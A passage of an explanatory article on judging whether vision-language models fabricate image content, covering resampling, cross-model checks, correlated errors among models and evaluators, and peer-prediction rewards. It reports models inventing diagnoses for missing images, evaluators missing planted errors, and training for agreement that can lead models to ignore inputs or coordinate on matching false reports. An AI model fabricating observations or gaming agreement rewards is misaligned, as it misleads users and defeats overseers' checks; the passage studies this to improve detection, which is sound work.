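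Resampling also works better when the judge asks a specific question, even if the judge only wants to know whether the image is abnormal. Suppose that 80% of a model's invented diagnoses are diseases, and that no two of them name the same disease. A judge who asks for the diagnosis will usually get different answers. If the judge asks only whether the image is abnormal, two requests will give the same answer 68% of the time, because every disease counts as a "yes".

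Repeated requests can also reveal that an image is missing, which agreement scores don't capture. If the model reports that there is no image in one answer out of ten, a judge who asks once will probably not find out, but asking ten times will produce at least one such report 65% of the time. That single report should count for more than nine matching diagnoses and is a good reason to check the upload.

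### When the image is attached

A judge usually assumes the model received the image. In Futurism's *AI Fata Morgana*, Asadi asks how far we can trust a model that reports melanoma in an image it was given, now that we know it may report melanoma without one.

Mercor (2026), a company that supplies training data to AI developers, showed four newer models the same normal ECG five times each. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro reported signs of a heart attack and recommended emergency treatment on every run. GPT-5.5 named a specific dangerous pattern in four of five runs. Resampling would have given the judge false confidence in all four models.

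This is a company's own test with a single ECG, and five runs are too few to estimate exact rates. A model that invented these signs 55% of the time would still invent them in all five runs in about one test out of twenty. The test also can't show whether the models misread the ECG or ignored it. Gemini 3 Pro commonly diagnosed STEMI when given no ECG at all, which makes the text prior a plausible but unproven explanation.

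In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such behaviour inside two open vision-language models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They asked each benchmark question with and without its image, along with four rewordings. They labelled the answer given with the image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said it could not answer without the image. They set aside cases where the two answers were confident but different, because the model might have used the image or might have invented something else.

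They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing its input), to predict the label. For the main test, they trained on matched pairs with the same image and nearly the same question but different labels. Simple probes were right 65% to 75% of the time for Ovis and 57% to 72% for Qwen, depending on the benchmark, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier trained on the same pairs but given only the words of the answers was right 45% to 67% of the time. The wording of a single answer therefore barely reveals its label, which is a problem for a judge who has only the text.

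The study's weak point is its labeling. A model may give the same answer with and without the image because its guess happened to be right. If it guesses that the sky is blue and then correctly reports a blue sky from the photograph, Ben-Levi and colleagues' rule can label the second answer mirage-like even though it is grounded. Such coincidences must be common. GPT-5.1 got 47.9% of MMMU-Pro right without images and 76.0% right with them, so it must have given the same correct answer both times on at least 23.9% of the questions, even if it used the images whenever it had them. The other label has the opposite problem, because a model that declines to answer without an image may still ignore the image when it has one.

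Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are heuristic and that their results are correlations. They also report that accuracy on matched pairs rises from 71% to 97% for the same activations when a probe compares the model's activations with and without the image. Those figures need particular caution because the label depends on whether the model declined to answer without the image, and activations from the run without the image may simply reveal that it declined.

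They also propose that mirages come in two kinds. In one, the model answers from clues in the text alone. In the other, the text doesn't contain enough clues, so the model forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there and answers from that. Their evidence is that the labels were easier to predict on VQA-RAD than on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA. GPT-5-mini judged that 98% of the questions with mirage-like answers in VQA-RAD needed the image, compared with 58% in MMMU-Pro and 50% in MedXpertQA. But when they trained separate probes for questions that did and didn't seem to need the image, accuracy did not improve. They call the idea a hypothesis, and it remains fairly speculative.

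If they are right, a judge cannot rely on removing clues from the question. With Ovis, the text of an average MMMU-Pro question about tripled the probability of the correct answer, while the text of a VQA-RAD question lowered it by about a third. Ovis still often gave the same answer to VQA-RAD questions with and without the image, but many of those are yes/no questions, so some of the matches will be coincidences.

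### Questions that give less away

Responses to the Stanford paper disagree about where the fault lies. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of large language models, wrote in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models* that the chest X-ray result means "something is deeply wrong". The blog post *AI Can Pass Visual Tests With Its Eyes Closed* (2026) replies that the problem is mainly in the benchmarks, whose questions can be answered from text alone, rather than in models that bypass vision altogether.

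Asadi and colleagues provide good evidence for the second view. They removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without its image. On the 428 MMMU-Pro questions that remained, the three models scored 67% to 73% with the images, which they could not have done without using them. About three-quarters of each benchmark was removed, but that share overstates how many questions can be answered from their text alone. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, and on 58% with four options.

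The same filter left 240 questions on MicroVQA, and the models scored 15% to 23% on them with the images, close to chance. These may have been the hardest questions, or the models may have made little use of the microscope images and repeated the wrong answers they had given without them. A model's use of images in one field therefore does not reliably predict its use of them in another.

If the reply is right that models produce convincing mirages because the questions give away the answers, a blind judge can choose questions with low guess rates, such as ones about the plate rather than the sky. Benchmark flaws don't explain why models describe absent images at all, since the Phantom-0 questions had no answer options that could hint at the answer. But a judge can tolerate invented plates as long as they differ from one request to the next.

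A model can score poorly without images and still give consistent answers. One that always invents the license plate BYR 3342 will almost never be right, but its answers will always match. Asadi and colleagues' 200 repeated requests covered medical images, not plates, so a judge would have to measure how often invented plates match by asking many times with no file attached.

Often the judge also cannot choose the question. Someone who photographs a mole wants to know whether it is melanoma, and the model may be inclined to say yes from the text alone, whatever the photograph shows. The judge can add a question whose answer is harder to guess, such as what number is on a ruler next to the mole. But even if the model reads the ruler correctly every time, its diagnosis could still be based on the word "mole" rather than the photograph.

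## Are separate models independent witnesses?

If a model always invents the plate BYR 3342, asking it again won't expose the invention. A model from another company probably has different habits, so a plate that both models report is more likely to be in the photograph. Suppose the first model's guess rates are g₁, g₂ and so on, and the second model's guess rates for the same answers are h₁, h₂ and so on. Two independent inventions then match with this probability:

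P(agreement | both fabricated) = g₁h₁ + g₂h₂ + g₃h₃ + …

The value of a second model as a witness depends on how much its pattern of guesses differs from the first model's. Suppose half the number plates the first model invents are KVD 4817. Two of its inventions will then match at least 25% of the time. If the second model picks evenly from a thousand plates, its inventions will match the first model's at most 0.1% of the time. But if the second model guesses each colour for the sky as often as the first does, it adds nothing on that question, because their guesses agree as often as two guesses from one model.

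### Checking a description against other models

*CrossCheckGPT* (2024) turns this idea into a way of ranking models by how much they hallucinate, without anyone having to write correct descriptions first. It assumes that independent systems are unlikely to produce the same hallucination, and it offers two ways to score a sentence from a model's description:

- For the explicit score, several other models each write a number of descriptions of the same input. As in SelfCheckGPT, a language model checks which of them support the sentence, and the score is the share that don't.
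- For the implicit score, each of the other models receives the input together with the sentence and looks for errors in it. A language model turns each reply into a yes or a no, and the score is the share that found an error.

A weighted version gives more influence to models whose own descriptions vary little. That seems unwise when the worry is fabrication, because a model that repeatedly invents the same detail also varies little.

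The image test compared nine models. Annotators labelled 3,237 claims from 270 of the models' descriptions as factual or hallucinated. The implicit score ranked the models almost as the annotators' labels did, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). The correlation was 0.75 for the explicit score and −0.10 for SelfCheckGPT, which compares a model only with itself. These figures are uncertain because there were so few models, and the implicit score's correlation with a ranking from two standard benchmarks was only 0.50.

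A blind judge usually has to assess a single description, which is harder than ranking models. For individual descriptions, the best version of the implicit score had a correlation of 0.53 with the annotators' labels, compared with 0.37 for the explicit score and 0.21 for SelfCheckGPT. Consulting other models clearly helps but leaves many errors unexplained.

The method also works on sound and video, though only in its explicit form. *CrossCheckGPT* used 175 videos for which people had written separate descriptions of what could be seen and heard, and measured how well each model's account fitted these descriptions. For individual videos, the explicit score had a correlation with this measure of 0.79 for sights and 0.68 for sounds, compared with 0.66 and 0.51 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.31 and 0.02 for the implicit score. Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the models tested, often made up sounds when given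 a silent video.

*CrossCheckGPT* recommends the explicit score for open-ended tasks where descriptions vary a lot, and the implicit score for other tasks. A judge worried about fabrication has another reason to prefer the explicit score: the second model never reads the first one's description, so it can't copy an invented detail, such as a cyclist, from it.

Earlier results on text suggested that some models make poor witnesses for each other. Vicuna, which is based on Llama 2, appeared to hallucinate less than Mistral when all the models providing evidence were also based on Llama 2, but more than Mistral when they were all based on Mistral.

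### A committee that can see the image

*Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system, entered in a competition to find hallucinated passages in vision-language models' answers in English, French, Italian and Chinese. It uses a committee of five models, two based on Gemma 4 and one each on Mistral-Small, Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.6. Each model sees the image and marks text in the answer as unsupported by it, and the system counts a character as hallucinated if at least two models marked it. Ehsan and colleagues trained four of the models on labelled examples, giving each a different sample so that their errors would be less alike.

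The committee came first in three of the four languages. Its votes also tracked the judgements of the three people who had annotated each answer:

| Committee members who marked a character | Average number of annotators who marked it (out of three) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 1.54 |
| 5 | 2.07 |

A split vote therefore often means that people would disagree too. A blind judge could read a 3–2 vote as a sign that the claim is debatable and a 5–0 vote as a sign that most people would call it an error.

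The judge should be more careful when no member objects. Most characters fall in the first row, and Ehsan and colleagues' counts imply that about 45% of the annotators' marks were on characters that no committee member had marked. Some of those marks are disputable, since most were made by only one of the three annotators. But Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that the committee can miss long, fluent hallucinations if fewer than two members notice them. How often all five models miss the same error depends on whether they fail independently.

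### Wrong answers in common

Models have correlated errors if they are wrong on the same items more often than chance would produce. The largest study of this, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), uses text. It compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a public leaderboard. Among questions that both models in a pair got wrong, it counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. On average they agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

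Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, because people who write test questions try to make some wrong options tempting. Two models with nothing in common might therefore choose the same wrong option. That would change the explanation for their agreement, but the agreement would still mislead a judge who trusts matching answers.

More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for which company made them. On HELM, coming from the same company raised agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two models. So a judge who consults the best model from each of two companies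 may get less variety than expected.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested newer models and found even more agreement on wrong answers. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

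None of this shows that models misperceive the same images. The closest evidence is *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026), which tested 17 vision-language models from eight families on tens of thousands of questions about images. Models in a family share an architecture and training method, as do the five versions of Qwen2.5-VL tested. On VQAv2, a set of questions about everyday photographs, the correlation between two models' records of right and wrong answers averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. Across the study's three question sets, the 17 models varied about as much as 2.5 to 3.6 independent ones would.

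Voting therefore improved accuracy only slightly. A vote weighted by accuracy was right on 86.7% of the VQAv2 questions, compared with 86.3% for the best single model. On 2.5% of the questions, a wrong majority outvoted that model's correct answer.

*Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports that, on the college-level questions of MMMU, error correlations are high between models with the same architecture and low between models with different architectures. The two studies agree that related models make poor second witnesses but disagree on how independent unrelated models are, perhaps because their questions differ. Almost every model will fail on a photograph too dark to make out, whereas only some may fail on a question about electronics.

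### Images that several models ignore

A shared wrong answer might be a misreading, in which case both models did use the image. For a judge of fabrication it is more worrying if several models ignore the same part of the same image. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, tested this on six open models: two versions of LLaVA, three of Qwen and Idefics3. The test works as follows:

1. A program takes the main noun from the question, such as "spoon" in "Is there a spoon in the image?"
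2. An object detector finds the matching region and another program traces its outline. If the detector finds nothing convincing, the test uses the whole image.
3. The program blurs that region.
4. The model answers the question with the original image and again with the blurred one, and the test compares the probabilities it gives to each possible next word.

The Visual Sensitivity Index, or VSI, measures how far those probabilities move:

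VSI = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + …

Here each p is the probability of a word with the original image, and each q is its probability after blurring. If blurring changes none of the probabilities, the index is 0. Suppose a model can answer only yes or no and gives "yes" a probability of 90%. The index is 0.04 if blurring lowers that probability to 80%, and 0.37 if blurring lowers it to 50%. Zhang calls a model insensitive to an image when the index is below 0.05.

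By that standard, the models were insensitive to between 40% and 97% of the images, depending on the model and the question set. They still used the images to some extent. When Zhang blurred the whole image instead of only the relevant region, Qwen3-VL was insensitive to only 6% of a sample of 200, compared with about 42%.

Zhang then ranked the images by sensitivity for each model and compared the rankings. The mean rank correlation across all pairs of models and three question sets was 0.40. It was 0.51 for pairs from the same family and still 0.37 for pairs from different families. The correlation was highest on POPE, which asks whether an object is present (0.55), and lower on the other two sets (0.34 and 0.32). Among the pairs tested for chance agreement, even the lowest correlation (0.20) was well above what chance would produce.

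The models' vision encoders did register the blurring. Zhang took 83 images on which Qwen3-VL was insensitive to blurring and trained a simple classifier on each encoder's output to tell blurred images from clear ones. The classifiers were right 72% to 79% of the time, but the models' top answers changed on only 2% to 11% of the images. Zhang concludes that the encoder passes on information that the language model does not use. Although the images were chosen for Qwen3-VL's insensitivity, the other five models also changed their answers on at most 11% of them, which is further evidence that the models share this insensitivity.

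The most alarming cases for a judge who relies on several models are six images on which Qwen3-VL, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5 all gave wrong answers with more than 99% confidence. They answered that plainly visible objects were absent and gave wrong colours. Blurring the relevant region barely affected any of the three. But two of the three models are from the Qwen family. Zhang also chose the six images as illustrations, so they don't show how often such shared errors occur.

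An answer may also stay the same because the model can still recognise the blurred spoon, or can infer it from the bowl and napkin beside it. The classifier test doesn't rule this out, because an encoder can register that a patch is blurry even when no useful detail has been lost. If some spoons are easy to recognise when blurred, every competent model will identify them correctly and be insensitive to the blur. On POPE, errors were on average about 1.7 times as common among the least sensitive fifth of images as among the most sensitive fifth, but on another set, MMVP, there was no difference.

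A rank correlation of 0.40 also leaves plenty of room for models to differ, since one model's ranking accounts for only about 16% of the variation in another's. Separate models are therefore only partly independent witnesses, and a judge needs to know how much damage that amount of dependence can do.

### When every model agrees

Suppose three models are each right on 80% of questions with four options. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, all three are right on 51.2% of questions and all choose the same wrong option on 0.09%, so when all three agree, they are right 99.8% of the time.

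Now suppose that 10% of questions fool every model in the same way. To keep the overall accuracy at 80%, each model must be right on 8/9 of the remaining questions, and on those it picks any particular wrong option 1/27 of the time. If n models agree, the chance that they are right is

0.9 × (8/9)ⁿ / [0.9 × (8/9)ⁿ + 0.9 × 3 × (1/27)ⁿ + 0.1]

| Models, all in agreement | Right if errors are independent | Right if 10% of questions fool them all |
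|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 98% | 87% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 86% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 73% |

When a second model agrees with the first, confidence in their answer rises from 80% to 87%, but each further model that agrees lowers it. Ten models rarely all agree on an ordinary question, because at least one usually makes a mistake, but they always agree on a question that misleads them all. As the judge asks more models, a larger share of the unanimous answers therefore comes from these misleading questions.

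In this example, the correlation between two models' errors is 0.44, which is lower than Bugaud's average for unrelated vision-language models. But when both models are wrong, they give the same answer 93% of the time, compared with 60% on HELM, which makes their shared errors harder to detect by comparing answers.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) calculates the same effect for witnesses at an identity parade. The calculation starts from even odds of guilt. In a fair parade, a witness picks the suspect 52% of the time if the suspect is guilty and 13% of the time if not. But 1% of parades are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and in those each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. Under these assumptions, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses and then falls. Even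 if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, ten matching identifications are weaker evidence than three.

Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule in ancient Jewish law. Under the rule, the Sanhedrin, which had 23 judges in ordinary capital cases, acquitted a defendant if all of them found him guilty. In Gunn and colleagues' model of an identity parade, when 23 witnesses are unanimous, guilt is barely more likely than innocence.

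A shared text prior has much the same effect as a biased parade. If every model reports a blue sky whatever the photograph shows, their agreement doesn't change the probability that the sky is blue. This is milder than the case in the table, where the shared answer is always wrong.

The same arithmetic implies that a split vote can be more reliable than a unanimous one. If traps fool every model without exception, a nine-to-one vote among ten models is almost certainly right, because traps never produce a split. The advantage shrinks if models sometimes avoid traps. If each model does so 5% of the time and overall accuracy stays at 80%, the majority is right in about 92% of nine-to-one votes and 81% of unanimous ones. A judge cannot gain this advantage by adding a model that answers at random, because that model would also dissent on traps.

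The models on a real panel are sometimes all wrong about the same item. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models labelled 1,000 text items. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors were independent, we would expect all nine to be wrong on fewer than one item. If the nine also chose the same wrong label each time, their unanimous verdicts were right only 85% of the time, and a judge who held debates only over disagreements would not have heard a debate about any of the 51 items.

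### Planted errors that sighted models miss

A judge can show one model's description to a second model, along with the image, and ask whether it is accurate, instead of collecting separate descriptions. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote good answers to 600 questions about images, then rewrote them with planted errors, for example by changing a dalmatian to a labrador or adding a statue to a park. People checked the results and set aside harmless edits, such as paraphrases.

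Four models then acted as evaluators: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5. When they scored one answer at a time, 25% to 48% of the planted errors did not change the score, depending on the model and the instructions. When they saw both answers and had to pick the better one, they failed to choose the original for 12% to 23% of the errors. Wrong objects, attributes and positions, which are the errors a blind judge needs help with, were among the hardest to catch in single answers.

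Khan and colleagues recommend the side-by-side comparison, but their evaluators preferred the original to a harmless edit 77% to 88% of the time, the same range as for the planted errors. The evaluators may have been reacting to something other than the error, such as small differences in style. Single scores also changed about as often for harmless edits (50% to 74%) as for planted errors (52% to 75%). A changed score is therefore almost worthless as evidence of an error, with a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.2 for any evaluator.

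The results for single answers are the relevant ones, because the blind judge would have only one description and one score, without the original answer for comparison. The judge should also ask for the evaluator's reasons and read them, because evaluators sometimes pointed out an error without lowering the score.

These results measure how often each evaluator misses an error, not whether evaluators miss the same ones. If three evaluators each miss 30% of errors, the share that all three miss is only 2.7% if their misses are independent, but 30% if they miss the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that models share errors in text. A model acting as judge overrated less accurate models because it accepted their wrong answers whenever it would have given the same ones.

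### Choosing witnesses and measuring their dependence

A judge can summarise dependence by asking how many independent witnesses a panel is worth. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) use this formula:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, the panel counts as n independent witnesses, and if ρ is 1, it counts as one. *SynthAVE* (2026) applies the same formula to 21 judges that label products for online shops. Most of these judges are the same few models with different prompts or settings.

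| Panel | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues: five open models with two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 of 10 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 0.39 | 2.2 of 9 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.36 | 2.6 of 21 |

Hossain and colleagues' panels picked the better of two written answers, so their correlations may not carry over to photographs. Still, in the second row, three leading models from three companies were together worth less than one and a half independent witnesses, even though each was right more than 90% of the time.

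Models from different families are usually better second witnesses. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, so a model from a new family added more than a new prompt did. But among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, pairs from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as pairs of Gemini models (0.40).

Mixing strong and weak models increased independence more. Leading models and small open ones shared few errors (correlation 0.07), and adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8. But the accuracy of the majority vote rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, and the three leading models in the table reached 93.3% by themselves. Small models' errors may be independent simply because they are scattered. If a model can't read licence plates, its answers don't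 help identify a plate, even if they are independent of other models' answers.

The same tension affects the obvious remedy of giving each family one vote. On the VQAv2 questions where a wrong majority had outvoted the best model, Bugaud found that this raised accuracy from 0% to 26%. But it gave weak families the same weight as strong ones and lost 1.5 points on the much larger group of easy questions. His figures imply that the gain and the loss roughly cancelled out. A refined version gained about half a point on VQAv2 but lost 0.6 points on a set of questions about text in images, where the largest family was also the best at reading. For a plate, the judge may do better to trust one model that reads well than to take a vote.

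To find out how dependent a particular set of models is, the judge needs some images with known answers. A sighted helper could label them, or a blind person could photograph objects that they can identify by touch. Suppose that two models are each right on 80 of 100 such photographs. If they err independently, they should both be wrong on about four. If they are both wrong on twelve, the correlation between their errors is

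(0.12 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5

and the pair is worth 1.3 witnesses. A hundred photographs give only a rough estimate, since the count of twelve could easily have been seven or seventeen by luck.

The judge can also skip the formula and count how often the models were right when they agreed, which is closer to what the judge wants to know. In this example, both models are right on 72 photographs. If they always give the same answer when both are wrong, they agree on 84 photographs and are right on 86% of them. This count is also safer than an average correlation, which can be misleading. Hossain and colleagues found that when a few judges in a panel share a weakness, the measured correlation may fall even as majority decisions get worse. The labelled photographs should resemble the ones the judge will ask about, since models that rarely fail together on photographs of kitchens may do so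 more often on photographs of skin lesions.

Such a test measures shared errors of every kind, including misreadings. To measure shared inventions, the judge can send each model the question without the file and compare the answers they make up. This requires no labels. For example, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named different tissues when Asadi and colleagues asked about a missing slide. The judge would have to repeat the comparison for new versions of the models, particularly if their developers had rewarded them for agreeing.

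In the street example, suppose three models from different families each receive the file in a separate session, and all three report KVD 4817. They are very unlikely to have all invented the same plate, unless they also invent matching plates when there is no photograph. But they could easily have all misread it the same way, because the same mud covers the same character for each of them.

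## What happens when models are rewarded for agreeing?

When two models that were never rewarded for agreeing give the same answer, it is usually because they used the same photograph or learned the same habits from similar training. If a developer rewards them for agreeing, they may also agree because the reward has made their answers more predictable. Often the easiest way to become predictable is to ignore the image, since models that always report a blue sky will agree with each other whatever the photograph shows.

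This can happen without any plan to deceive, because training makes rewarded answers more likely and a match on an invented plate is rewarded as much as a match on a real one. If training makes a model choose KVD 4817 for 95% of the plates it invents, two invented plates will match about 90% of the time. Grounded descriptions match equally often in the earlier street example, so a match would not help the judge tell them from invented ones.

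Models can come to share errors by three routes, and the evidence for them is uneven:

- Shared defaults need no reward at all. Models with similar training fall back on similar guesses, and the correlated errors of unrelated vision-language models are good evidence that this happens.
- Agreement can also be something that models learn when training rewards it. Experiments with text have produced this repeatedly, sometimes with disastrous results for accuracy. The evidence from images is thinner.
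- Deliberate coordination would mean that models give matching false reports on purpose. The theory of such rewards treats this mainly as a risk that its proofs set aside.

### Paying reporters when nobody knows the truth

Years before developers began rewarding large language models for agreeing, economists were studying how to reward reports that nobody can verify. For example, a website that pays for product reviews cannot check what a reviewer thought of the product, so it may compare each review with other people's. Peer prediction is the theory of how to pay people by comparing their reports when the reports can't be checked against the truth.

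The simplest scheme gives two models a point each whenever their reports match, so the developer doesn't need correct answers. As an invented example, suppose the models report whether chest X-rays are normal, 80% of the X-rays are normal, and a model that uses the image is right 90% of the time. If both models use the images, they match 82% of the time, because they are both right on 81% of the X-rays and both wrong on 1%. If both always report "normal", they match every time, which is the same score they would get if they never misread an X-ray.

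Neither model gains by being the first to use the images. If its partner always reports "normal", a model that reports what it finds will match only 74% of the time. Game theorists call this an uninformative equilibrium because neither model gains by changing alone and the reports contain no information about the X-rays. Honest reporting is also an equilibrium in this example, but it earns a lower reward.

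Rewarding matching reports can also lead a reporter who has looked to misreport what they saw. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, give an example in which a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a reviewer likes a good product 85% of the time and a bad one 45% of the time. A reviewer who disliked the product should still think there is a 54% chance that the next reviewer will like it. If the website pays reviewers for matching the next review, this reviewer can expect to earn more by claiming to have liked the product.

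Their remedy pays for helping to predict the other report:

1. The reviewer says only whether they liked the product.
2. The website uses this report to calculate the probability that another reviewer will say they liked it.
3. It compares that probability with the other reviewer's actual report and pays by a proper scoring rule, which is a formula whose expected payment is highest when the probability is accurate. One such rule is the logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened.

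If the reviewer who disliked the product says so, the website predicts a 54% chance of a favourable report from the other reviewer, and the expected score is 0.54 log 0.54 + 0.46 log 0.46, or −0.69. If the reviewer lies, the website predicts a 71% chance, and the expected score is 0.54 log 0.71 + 0.46 log 0.29, or −0.75. The reviewer's expected score is therefore higher for telling the truth, as long as the other reviewer is honest.

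That condition is the weak point. If all reviewers claim to like everything, the website always predicts a 71% chance of a favourable report and always receives one, so each reviewer scores log 0.71, or −0.34. Honest reviewers average −0.63 with the same figures. Reviewers therefore score higher when they all claim to like everything than when they are all honest, and again no reviewer gains by being the only one to stop.

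### Comparing agreement across different items

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) fixes this by using many items. Its scheme rewards two reporters for agreeing about the same item, then subtracts how often their reports agree on different items. Two models that always report "normal" agree just as often about different X-rays as about the same one, so their reward is zero. The table applies this scheme to the X-ray example.

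| What both models do | Matches on the same X-ray | Matches across different X-rays | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the image and report what they find | 82% | 62% | 0.20 |
| Always report "normal" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Report "normal" at random, 80% of the time | 68% | 68% | 0 |
| Report "normal" if the file number is even | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

For reports with two possible values, Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that making an effort and reporting honestly is an equilibrium under their scoring rule, and that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. The rule compares how often reports match on the same item with how often they match on different items. A blind judge could use this comparison as a check, because it requires only the reports. If two models' descriptions of different street photographs match as often as their descriptions of the same one, their agreement is not evidence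 of what either photograph shows.

The proof assumes that a reporter learns about an item only by examining it, so it doesn't cover the last row of the table. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, object that reporters nearly always have other information they can use. Students who grade one another's essays can see the length and the grammatical mistakes at a glance. If they all grade by length, they will agree on each essay while giving different essays different grades. In the table, two models that follow the file number earn more than twice as much as two that use the images. They would also earn more than models that never misread an X-ray, which would get 0.32.

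Gao and colleagues proved that no scheme based only on the reports can rule this out if it must work for any group of three or more reporters, without advance knowledge of how their observations are distributed. Suppose that an irrelevant signal takes no effort to observe and varies from item to item in exactly the same pattern as the useful one. A scheme that receives only reports must then give the same reward for either signal, so every reporter is better off using the one that takes no effort.

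Their solution is to compare some reports with those of a trusted observer. In the X-ray example, suppose the effort of using the image is equivalent to losing 0.05 points, and an expert who is always right checks some of the X-rays. On those, a model's reward is its agreement with the expert minus their agreement across different X-rays. If all other reports earn a fixed reward, the expert needs to check about 20% of the X-rays to make using the images worthwhile, whatever the other model does. If the other reports earn the reward in the table, the expert must check about 63% before two models that use the images earn more than two that follow the file number. Comparing the models with each other increases the number of checks needed because the checks then have to outweigh what the models earn from their shared shortcut.

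Dasgupta and Ghosh dismissed random checks as too wasteful at the scale required, but Gao and colleagues point to a system of random checks that worked well over three years in a large class. A judge that cannot see the images would need a helper that can, but only for some of the images.

### Matching labels without the picture

The ESP Game was designed to collect labels for image search. It paired strangers online, showed them the same picture and gave them points when they typed the same label. The players could not communicate or use labels already assigned to the picture. A player who recognised an oak had little reason to type "oak", because the partner was more likely to type "tree", "leaves" or "green".

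*Rethinking the ESP Game* (Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber, 2009) describes a program that played the game without using the picture. It predicted the next label from the off-limits ones, based on how often labels had occurred together on other pictures. With "car" and "suv" off limits, for example, it tried "wheels", "vehicle" and then "truck". In 205 games with human partners, it matched its partner on 69% of 1,335 pictures, after entering about four labels per picture.

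The program needed those earlier labels to match often. It matched on 81% of the pictures that had at least one, and the counts imply that it matched on only about one in ten of the rest, so general habits such as typing colours were not enough. The off-limits labels came from people who had seen the picture, and they contained enough information for the program to guess what another person would type. A judge's question, or a description quoted from an earlier session, can help a model in the same way.

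Robertson and colleagues say the labels were true, but object that the game used human effort to collect labels a program could have predicted. They proposed giving players −log₂ p points for a match, where p is the probability the program gives to the label. "Red" would then earn little on a picture already labelled "sunset" and "sky", and more on one labelled "face" and "nose". With the guess rates used earlier for the street photograph, a match on a blue sky (89%) would earn 0.17 points, and a match on a plate (one in a thousand) would earn about 10. This removes most of the reward for obvious answers, but two players who shared an arbitrary code that the program couldn't predict would still score well.

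### Agents that agreed about noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, studied two small neural networks that had to develop such a code. Both received the same two photographs. One network, the Sender, also knew which photograph was the target and sent one of 100 initially meaningless symbols. The other, the Receiver, used the symbol to choose a photograph, and both earned a reward if it chose the target. The photographs showed 463 kinds of object, and the two in each pair always showed different kinds, so symbols for "beaver" or "telephone" would have been an obvious solution.

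After training, the two networks chose the right photograph essentially every time. When Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced the image data with random numbers, which depict nothing, the networks still succeeded 95% of the time (guessing would give 50%). In a harder version of the game, the Sender and Receiver got different photographs of the same two kinds of object, which should have encouraged them to use symbols for kinds of object. Networks trained on that version still chose correctly for 87% of the random-number pairs.

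The two networks had come to represent images in nearly the same way, but their representations had little to do with what the images showed. Bouchacourt and Baroni measured how similar each network's internal representations of different images were, then compared the resulting patterns. The correlation was 0.98 between the two networks, but only 0.33 between either network and the original image data. The Sender's representations of two avocado photographs had become very different, while its representations of a cabin in a field and a telephone had become almost identical. In the four runs out of 100 in which the networks failed to communicate, their representations stayed closer to the original data.

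The networks did use their input. When Bouchacourt and Baroni swapped the target within a pair of random inputs, the Sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. The symbols apparently reflected some low-level comparison between the two items, so they were not fabricated, but they did not mean what an observer would have assumed. This is close to Gao and colleagues' cheap signal, and it shows that training can find one without anybody proposing it. But these networks started with meaningless symbols, whereas a current vision-language model starts with words that already have meanings, and a reward for agreement would have to make it depart from those meanings.

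### A model's own majority answer as the reward

Developers now use agreement as a training reward for language models, mainly on problems for which they lack correct answers. The usual method works like this:

1. The model answers a question many times, for example 32.
2. A program treats the most common answer as if it were correct.
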